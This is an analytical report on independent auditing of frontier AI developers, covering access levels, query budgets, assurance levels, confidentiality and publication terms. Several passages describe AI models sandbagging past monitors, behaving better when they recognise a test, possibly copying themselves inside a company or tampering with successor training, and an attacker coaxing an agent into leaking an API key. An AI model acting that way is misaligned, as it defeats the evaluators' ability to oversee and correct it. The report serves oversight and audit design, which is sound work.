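Mowshowitz judged that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not Altman's post of 12 September. This looks to him like a retreat from the stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something closer to that promise.

Transluce, one of the assessors, supports his main point. It wrote that the internal information it will see has not generally been available to outside evaluators, but that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Its statement deserves more weight than an outside critic's because it knows the terms of its access and has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, since it hopes to return in 2027.

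Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that, by her reading, only two of the four assessors could talk to OpenAI's staff at all, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Few people would say someone had an employee's access if that person could discuss the company's work only with approved colleagues and could not read its messages.

OpenAI has defended the depth of the access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time.

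Ahmad may well be right about the depth of access. Raw chains of thought and checkpoints from an unfinished training run are sensitive, and ordinary customers never see them. But an employee's access is also broad, and OpenAI has kept each assessment narrow. The Accord requires less than Altman promised. As Anthropic describes it, companies that signed it promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI has done so with several. On the evidence up to early December, OpenAI can plausibly claim to have met that commitment. It has not yet kept Altman's promise, but it still could, because he set no deadline.

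### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies have disclosed much less. In February and March 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and see their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved what METR could disclose in the public one.

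METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. For Google and Meta, the exercise went well beyond testing a finished product. But METR mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to share, whereas auditors inside a company can follow up on what they find.

xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX, has given METR access to models and tokens, the credits that pay for using them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, without any involvement from either company. For Microsoft, the clearest statement is still Nadella's general support.

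The only embedded assessments Charnock and colleagues described in late September were at Anthropic and OpenAI. What the other four companies had arranged by early December is harder to establish, since some agreements may be private or little noticed. Even a company that has signed the White House Accord could partner with an auditor without embedding anyone at the company, because a partnership does not by itself determine what the auditor may see.

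## What access to the models does an audit need?

Companies have so far granted model access ranging from prompts sent through an API to checkpoints from an unfinished training run. In a January paper, Charnock and colleagues sort external access into three grades. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some ways to modify it. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and change almost anything inside the model.

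### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new model can write code that breaks into a hospital's network. If **prompting** is the only access allowed, the auditor can ask for the code and try it on a mock network. If the code works, the model has a dangerous capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, refuse to use it, or need a better prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, and black-box methods such as prompting have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

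The model's **written reasoning** can help explain a failure. It may show that the model worked out the attack and then decided to withhold it, or that it suspected a test. But models can leave things out of their reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report in their September paper on embedded assessments that OpenAI found its Astra model, when prompted to underperform on purpose, could do so in ways that escaped monitors built to catch it.

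Testing a **version without refusal training**, often called "helpful-only", lets auditors see what a criminal could do after getting round the model's refusals. It can also expose deceptive tendencies that safety training has suppressed without removing. Auditors may also want to switch off the separate filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, because these too can hide what the model is able to do.

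**Fine-tuning** access lets the auditor train the model on examples of attack code and test it again, which can reveal abilities that no prompt had drawn out. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, and it matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

**Activations**, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, can reveal things the model never writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%, but its activations showed unspoken signs of the same suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. Researchers can also alter activations. When Anthropic did this to suppress two of its models' sense that they were in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

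Anthropic's own staff did that work. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, although Goodfire may have done so since, in its assignment at OpenAI. The evidence for giving auditors such access therefore comes mainly from companies' internal research and from experiments with open models.

**Comparing checkpoints** shows when a behaviour appeared. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor with only the final version could have measured the higher rate but not traced it to that stage. Auditors can compare checkpoints without seeing the model's internals, so Charnock and colleagues class checkpoints as black-box access, along with written reasoning and helpful-only versions.

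A charter should name each of these items, because researchers define labels such as "black-box" differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word) in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class access to logits as grey-box. A company that promised "black-box access" but withheld logits would break its promise under the first definition but not the second.

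### What the EU Code means by "appropriate" access

The EU Code of Practice says that "appropriate" access may follow best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each:

- **Best practice** is black-box access with a minimum of information. It includes written reasoning, checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and might suit a minor update to an existing model.
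- **The state of the art** adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind the model's word choices, and more detail about the company's own tests. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- **More innovative** access is white-box, with comprehensive information. It might suit a release decision that depends on the auditors' results.

They think companies could provide the middle level today.

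The Code explicitly gives outside evaluators the least restricted model versions and the chains of thought for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have them before release too, because the cost and the security risk are about the same. That seems sensible, but a company's lawyers could read the Code differently, and Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

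Under the Code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### Time, computing power and query limits

Short deadlines and query caps reduce what auditors can do with any grade of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that testers often had to share a single capped API connection, so they ran out of queries before finishing a large test. With three weeks or less, auditors can usually run their existing tests, but they lack time to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

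Query limits matter because finding no failures in fewer attempts leaves room for a higher failure rate. Suppose a model fails each attempt at a task independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n for small p.

If an auditor runs 300 trials and sees no failure, the result supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that does a million such tasks a day could still fail at almost 10,000 of them. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean trials.

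Suppose that each trial takes an hour and costs $10 in computing power, and that the company lets the auditor run 20 at a time. The 300 trials take 15 hours and cost $3,000. The 30,000 trials take about two months, running continuously, and cost $300,000, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. By setting the query limit, the company also limits how strong a claim the auditor can support. A charter could require a company that wants to advertise a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to allow enough trials to check it.

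If auditors have deeper access and can see the probability the model gave to a dangerous answer, a single query may reveal a risk that would otherwise take thousands of samples to find. This works best for short answers, because a long task can go wrong in too many ways for auditors to add up all the probabilities.

More time has costs too: a long evaluation may delay a release, and it gives the company longer to change the model under test.

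Auditors also need some privacy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have to protect their held-out tests, which they keep secret from developers. If the company can read every query, it can learn the questions, and its next model may do well only because it was trained on them.

### When the model recognises a test

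The 3/n bound describes how the model behaves in the trials. It applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there, which is not the case if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does.

Suppose the model recognises a fraction a of the trials as tests and never fails in those, but behaves normally in the rest. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is then about 3/(n(1 − a)). If it recognises 90% of the trials, 300 clean trials give a bound of about 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials gives a bound. The auditor usually doesn't know a, so can't correct for it.

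Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how references to being tested affected its behavior. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't let outsiders make these edits, so an auditor with only black-box access could not have run the experiment.

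Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 figures don't fully support this, because awareness roughly halved the misbehaviour at most, and ordinary tests would still have caught much of it. Apollo wrote the piece with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and both want auditors to have more access. But a more capable model may be better at recognising tests and at concealing that it has recognised them, and auditors who can't examine its reasoning or activations have little chance of noticing.

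### Why testing the final checkpoint is too late

Companies use new models internally, often long before release, to write code and help with research. Apollo Research says a misaligned model might, for example, set itself running somewhere in the company without permission during that period, or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release comes too late to prevent either. A rule that requires testing before release never applies to a model the company keeps for internal use only. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", in a post that Axios quoted.

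Scheming may also be hardest to detect in the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is skilled at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too opaque for investigators to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may be less skilled or have reasoning that is easier to read. A tendency to scheme could therefore be detectable halfway through training but not at the end, even though the model still had it.

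Nobody has seen such a model emerge in real training. Apollo says it is very uncertain, but thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training. The argument from internal use doesn't depend on this, because even if the final version hid nothing, the auditors would have come too late to prevent earlier harm.

Auditors could send the company a fixed set of tests to run on checkpoints and get the transcripts back, which Apollo thinks companies should try right away. Or they could use the checkpoints directly through an API. Direct use is better because auditors can follow up on odd results and don't have to hand over their tests. Either way, they can work while training continues, so they need not delay the release.

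### How much confidence an audit can support

More access allows stronger conclusions, but only if auditors can also rule out errors and deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels around this problem. The table sets them out.

| Level | Access to models | What auditors take on trust | What they might conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
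| AAL-1 | Several versions through an API | Most of what the company tells them | They found no glaring problems in the system they tested | Skills that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to important systems | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
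| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Full access, with checks on the hardware itself | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

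At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. This would close a loophole in AAL-1, where a company could have auditors test one version and then release another.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet achievable, partly because nobody can reliably account for all of a company's computing power, so auditors can't rule out a secret training run. AAL-3 would also need several accredited auditors to stay for years, with authority to examine anything, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 would need tamper-evident records across the company's data centres and proof from the chips themselves of what they had run. Auditors might have to destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assurance this strong might one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States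 and China.

According to a rough estimate from January 2026, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The first date now looks optimistic, since neither the OpenAI pilots nor METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the scope of AAL-3. A company could reasonably promise AAL-2 in a charter, but not AAL-3, which auditors don't yet know how to do.

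### Rules for when access begins

A charter also has to specify when auditors get access. A participant in an online discussion of METR's early tests proposed a rule that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. Companies would adopt the rule through public agreements and enforce it themselves. METR might also see a log of who gains access, with codenames for models and staff.

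The rule's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on a release date, so it would cover a model that the company never intends to sell. Nobody would have to judge whether the model is dangerous before auditors could see it. Ten employees is an arbitrary threshold, though, and a company could avoid the rule by stopping at nine. A few employees can also now run thousands of AI agents on a new model, so a headcount may badly understate how much the company uses it. The rule would work better with a second trigger, such as the first time the model runs as an agent on the company's real systems.

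UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, describes a different approach, in which events that may raise the risk trigger a test. One such event is a model in training beating the previous best on general benchmarks. Another is a major change after release, such as a new tool or a longer memory for text. A test could also follow outside developments, such as research elsewhere that makes an existing model more capable. These triggers track the risk more closely than a headcount does, but someone has to decide which changes are "significant", and in a voluntary scheme that would probably be the company.

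Apollo's parity rule settles how deep the access should be, which these triggers leave open. If the company's own evaluators used a kind of access, outside evaluators get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, a company that steers its model's activations to hide the signs of a test would have to let auditors do the same. But a company with poor internal testing would have to give its auditors very little, so a charter would still need a minimum, such as the black-box items and 20 business days.

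Another suggestion from the online discussion is that the company should either switch off each safeguard for the auditors or state openly that its safety case depends on that safeguard. Auditors would then know whether they were testing the model's abilities or the strength of its defences.

### The costs to the company

Anthropic complained that the 2023 tests took a lot of engineering support. According to the same participant, who had inside knowledge of the work, this was because Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system while the testers needed a model that stayed online and answered quickly, and the contact people on both sides kept changing. In his view, once a company has set up the system, giving an evaluator access takes the click of a button. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the technical facts. Charnock and colleagues note in their September paper that a company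 can offer checkpoints over an API, as it does released models, at fairly low cost.

Other kinds of access take more work. The company may have to build secure tools for fine-tuning or for reading activations, and the engineers who understand these systems are usually busy. A named liaison would save them some time. Heavy computing use costs money however well the company organises it.

Companies also restrict access for security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and lists dangers such as theft of the model, stolen passwords, and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, so the list probably reflects developers' worries fairly well. The dangers differ by grade of access. A dishonest evaluator could use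 a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Someone with detailed probabilities can work out parts of the model's design, and someone with activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) might reconstruct some of its weights.

These are good reasons to keep the model on the company's own servers and to log what auditors do with it, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether. That is especially true of written reasoning and checkpoints, which auditors can use while the weights stay on those servers. Cost and security justify the most caution over white-box access, where the tools are least mature and a leak could do the most damage.

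## What should auditors see inside the company, and how are its secrets protected?

Some safety claims concern what a company's staff did, and no test of a model can check those. Suppose a company's policy requires testing a model's cyberattack abilities before every launch, and an executive may approve the release only after reading the results. An auditor with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could repeat the test and get the same score. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the company ran it before the launch or a week later, or what the executive had read when she approved the release. To find out, the auditor would need the dated test records, the approval itself, and a conversation with the executive.

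Suppose a company has told the public that its board hears about every serious incident. An AI agent deletes some files, and an engineer restores them and writes a note. To find out whether anyone told the board, an auditor would compare the incident log with the board's papers. A serious incident in the log that never reached the board would refute the company's claim. But staff may have left incidents out of the log, so the auditor would also ask engineers what they remember, even if the records matched perfectly.

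Apollo Research argues that the way a company runs and oversees a model often affects the risk as much as the model does. Anthropic seems to accept this. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it says it expects embedded evaluators to observe the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, and to speak directly to employees. It adds that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should have.

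### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide what auditors need into infrastructure, personnel and documentation.

**Infrastructure** means the company's working systems, such as its code, the sandboxes that contain its agents, its training environments, and the controls on access to model weights. An auditor might ask for an ordinary engineer's account and try to copy the weights, because a written policy shows only that the company intended the control to work. A company could build a replica for auditors to test remotely, but the auditors would struggle to verify that it matched the real system, which changes constantly. METR described one weakness it found in its March pilot at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

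Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt work. Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging the auditors' activity so that staff can filter out the alerts. Tagging is sensible for most tests, but it defeats the purpose of testing how staff respond to an alarm they believe is real.

**Personnel** access covers interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messages. Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which checks people skip when a deadline is close. An auditor who sits in on a release meeting can see whether the decision follows the written process. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire, and their answers included information missing from public documents. A questionnaire takes little time but lets a company word its answers carefully, while in an interview the auditor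 can follow up at once.

Charnock and colleagues warn that employees who are being watched may censor themselves, perhaps for fear of punishment, or move sensitive discussions to channels that auditors can't see. An auditor who can read every message may therefore learn less than one who can read fewer but has the staff's trust.

**Documents** include incident reports, test transcripts, records of release decisions, board minutes, and unredacted versions of published reports. They help an auditor establish dates and check a public claim against the evidence for it.

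An auditor that sees only a company's risk report can criticise the company's reasoning but has to take its facts on trust. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, METR also had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

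A company's records can be incomplete even when the company is honest. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from OpenAI's transcripts, because of technical resets and runs that ended early. They asked staff how OpenAI had put the data together and requested a fuller set.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that most assessments will need all three sources. In the launch example, the approval document gives a date, the system log can show that nobody changed it later, and the executive can explain what she knew when she signed. Auditors also need the skill to interpret this evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*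 (2026).

### The reasoned-refusal rule

A company can promise auditors a fixed list of materials, or it can promise to grant any relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend the second approach and want the company to tell the auditor its reason. The company then has to justify withholding material, whereas under a fixed list the auditor has to persuade the company to provide anything extra.

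Suppose an auditor finds that a safety test due before a launch took place nine days after the launch, and the decision record doesn't explain why. An engineer mentions that two managers discussed the delay in private messages. The auditor asks to read those messages.

If the company has promised auditors only test results, decision records and incident reports, it can refuse a request for internal messages without explanation and still keep its promise. If it had also promised internal messages, it might have to give the auditor all of them, including many unrelated to safety.

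Under the reasoned-refusal rule, the company must give a reason that applies to these particular messages. "Our messages are confidential" would not be specific enough, since it applies to every message the company has. If the company replies that one manager mentions his medical treatment, the auditor could ask for the conversation without those lines. If it replies that its lawyer gave advice in the same thread, that could justify withholding the advice but probably not the rest. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that messaging channels mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. A likely compromise is that the auditor uses a company laptop to read what these two managers wrote about the test during those nine days.

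One weakness of the rule is that the company judges its own reasons for refusing. An auditor who finds them poor can do little except protest and record the refusal in a limits statement, a public account of what it was not allowed to see. The company could also stall, and Charnock and colleagues accept that reviews may be delayed while it considers requests. A charter could reduce delays by setting a deadline, perhaps five working days, and naming the executive who decides. The auditor also has to know that something exists before asking for it, and in this case it knew about the messages only because an engineer happened to mention them.

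With a fixed list, the company can prepare secure access in advance and the auditor can start work on the first day. The two approaches work well together, with the list as the minimum and the company giving reasons if it refuses anything beyond it. In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI offers a fixed list but decides on further requests at its own discretion.

### What a company could lose

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative, which only works if the evaluators keep what they learn confidential.

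Model weights are the most obvious thing to steal, but a company's methods may be harder to protect because an auditor can remember them. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the November report on research acceleration to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to share the redacted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to rely on METR's reading of evidence that the committee can't see.

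Logs of how people use a model may also contain customers' secrets, such as medical questions, unreleased software or a law firm's drafts. Those customers trusted the AI company with their data and may never have heard of the auditor. Charnock and colleagues point to the research environments that hold sensitive health and statistical data, where staff screen material before it leaves. An AI company could screen material the same way, and remove names and other identifying details before auditors see the logs.

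Audits can also create a legal risk, because a company's opponents in court might obtain an auditor's notes about an AI incident. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a US bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. This puts a voluntary scheme at a disadvantage, because companies that invite auditors in take on a risk that others avoid. The contract can require auditors to warn the company of any legal demand for their notes, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, though the court may refuse. Charnock and colleagues think companies will largely have to accept this risk, since an audit that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide little assurance.

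Finally, audits take up staff time. Lawyers have to check documents for personal data, engineers have to explain their systems, and security staff may have to escort visitors. Much of this work resembles onboarding a new employee. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the drawbacks, though they had little experience to base this on.

### How to protect the secrets

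Letting auditors work inside the company's building may be safer than giving them remote access. Remote auditors often need a password or key that works over the internet, which a thief could steal and use. In a **reading room**, auditors can study sensitive material on machines the company controls. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the opposing side's source code on a secured computer at that side's lawyers' offices. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every visit. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms" for information they can't yet share freely.

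**Company hardware** extends this protection to the rest of the auditor's work. The company can limit each laptop to the systems the auditor needs, record what the auditor opens, and cut off access quickly if something looks wrong. **Vetting** guards against dishonest auditors, but it also lets the company keep out known critics, so a charter should require the company to explain any rejection.

**Graded confidentiality** means that fewer people see the more sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show certain information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For material too sensitive to share directly, they suggest AI-written summaries or analyses. But a summary can leave out an important detail, and if the company's own model writes it, auditors are relying on a system they may be there to investigate. Auditors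 would at least need to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

**Cooling-off periods** stop auditors from going straight to work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that if the restrictions are strong enough, auditors could in some respects pose less risk to a company's secrets than its own employees do, since employees may be free to join a rival at once.

On-site work also creates risks, because auditors may overhear conversations or see things outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating them away from unrelated work. This protects secrets, but it also makes auditors less likely to discover by chance a problem nobody had thought to mention.

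### When attackers target the auditor

An auditor that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its own systems. It sorts its data into four categories:

1. Material it has published.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and the keys to those models.
3. Results from private models or hidden reasoning, and keys to non-public models or models without their usual safeguards.
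4. Highly sensitive information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents at AI companies.

METR puts the last two categories behind information barriers, so that only some of its staff can reach them.

In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug in an AI-written app silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because it normally uses models heavily and partly because the credits were free, so it had no bill to check. The barriers worked in that the stolen key gave access only to public models.

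In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had put private-model data in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any non-public data.

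METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Its account is credible, since it includes embarrassing details and an outside security firm helped investigate. The account also gives AI companies good reason to worry, because sensitive data ended up in the wrong database even at one of the most experienced evaluators. If the companies had kept that data on their own machines, METR could not have exposed it this way.

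A charter could therefore set security duties for auditors in return for access. Auditors might have to keep each company's secrets separate, delete material on an agreed date, and report a breach promptly. After the March theft, METR alerted the AI company whose key the attacker had stolen. Small organisations should be able to meet these requirements, or only large consulting firms will qualify.

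### Protecting the auditor's tests

Auditors have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case in which one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if this is true of both sides. For example, an auditor may need to inspect training data that the company guards, while the company may want to watch the auditor's work to check that it stays within the agreed limits, which would reveal tests the auditor wants to keep secret.

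Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect an official test. Outside the test, it made the emission controls work less well. They suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI company wouldn't need to build a detector, because it usually knows when auditors are testing and it still controls the model.

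A company can also exploit knowledge of the auditors' scoring method. If it learns that they will grade a safety filter only on the share of dangerous requests caught, it can get an excellent score by setting the filter to block nearly everything, even though such a filter would be useless to customers.

If auditors come on a predictable date, managers can also tidy the files and coach the people the auditors will meet. Unannounced visits would help, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a company needs time to vet visitors and prepare their equipment. A permanently embedded team already has its laptops and clearances, so it could carry out a surprise check with much less preparation.

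The measures that protect the company's secrets also make it harder for auditors to keep their own. If the company owns the laptop an auditor uses, logs every search and reviews the auditor's notes, it can work out what the auditor suspects. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging, but warn that too much control over notes and records could undermine an audit's independence.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss several technical and institutional remedies. Some companies already promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning that they won't store the customers' queries, but an auditor may have no way to verify this. As a precaution, the creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

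A trusted intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

Cryptography could in principle prove that a company isn't recording an auditor's queries, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that achieved this when they wrote in 2025. Researchers had applied zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but only to protect the company's model during an audit.

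**Secure enclaves** are sealed-off areas of a chip where an evaluator could test a company's model without either side seeing the other's data. An early demonstration could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Auditors might find more if the company could watch them work. After the 2023 tests, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their "clever and well-designed" approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could get many of the same benefits by telling auditors more about its model. The auditors might then spend time rediscovering things the company already knows, but they would keep their independence.

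Until better technology exists, a charter could put the company's security team in charge of the logs of auditors' work and forbid the people who train and test models from reading them. Auditors could see a record of who had opened the logs and why. They would still have to trust the company to keep that record honestly, so they might do better to run their most valuable tests on their own machines whenever the company can safely let them.

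## Who decides what auditors may publish?

Suppose a company's policy requires ten safety tests before it launches a model, and an auditor finds that it ran three of them after launch. Whether the public learns this depends largely on the auditor's contract with the company. The contract could follow any of five rules, and each affects what readers can conclude when a report mentions no late tests or when no report appears.

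### From no publication to full editorial control

Under a no-publication rule, the auditor reports its findings only to the company. METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 worked roughly like this. The public can infer nothing from the auditor's silence, because the auditor would be silent whether it found ten late tests or none.

Under company approval, the company decides whether to release the auditor's report. If outsiders know that an audit took place but see no report, they have reason to suspect a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has a serious problem, and that the auditor would certainly find it. The company blocks every unfavourable report, and one in ten favourable reports also fails to appear, for ordinary reasons such as a dispute over costs. No report appears in 28% of cases (20% plus a tenth of 80%), and the company has a problem in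 20 of those 28, so the reader should raise the estimate from 20% to about 71%. An honest company therefore has a reason to publish, to avoid this suspicion. But a company that keeps its audits secret avoids it without publishing anything, so a charter that allows approval should at least require the company to announce each audit when it begins.

A company that can't block a report but can redact it on any ground can still remove whatever it likes. If the published report doesn't mention late tests, readers can't tell whether the auditor never checked the dates, checked them and found them in order, or wrote a paragraph about late tests that the company cut. Visible gaps would at least show readers where text was removed.

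If a company can remove material from a report only on listed grounds, readers have fewer possible explanations for an omission. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows five grounds, including security and individual privacy, and none of them easily covers the date of a safety test. If a report doesn't mention late tests, a reader could therefore take that as fair evidence that the auditor found none or didn't look for them. The letter also calls for a time limit on the company's review, without which the company could go on reviewing a report until the model was obsolete. The weak point is the intellectual property ground, which a determined lawyer could stretch to cover much of what happens inside an AI company.

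With full editorial control, the auditor alone decides what to leave out. Readers might still not know whether an omission protects a genuine secret or the auditor's relationship with the company. Unaffiliated researchers already have full editorial control, but they see nothing confidential. A company is unlikely to open its training records to someone who may publish them, so auditors who insisted on full control would probably get less access. It is more realistic to give the auditor control of the conclusions and the company some control over which evidence is published.

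### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions. But METR wrote that for both of its November publications, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had begun the work in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, so Anthropic's right to redact later reports may be narrower.

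Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

This rule is useful, but the word "simply" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is confidential, so an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence. OpenAI could cut that evidence and truthfully give confidentiality as its reason. One check would be whether the company removes the same kind of detail when it is flattering. If OpenAI let Apollo publish the number of alarms its monitors caught but not the number they missed, that would be grounds for suspicion. Only Apollo could make that comparison,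 so it would need permission to describe the pattern.

Apollo's agreement also has an attestation rule, which bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

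Attestation is defensible because engineers misremember dates or repeat rumours, and a company can fairly complain if an offhand remark appears in a public report as fact. But when staff know something that nobody has recorded, there may be no independent proof of it, and OpenAI then decides whether Apollo can use it.

A refusal is also hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because nobody can establish what happened, or because the account is true and embarrassing. A charter could require the company, within a fixed time, to confirm the statement, dispute it, or say it doesn't know. The auditor could publish the answer, and a company that disputed a true statement would risk much more than one that declined to comment.

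### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is the best test so far of what redaction does to an audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

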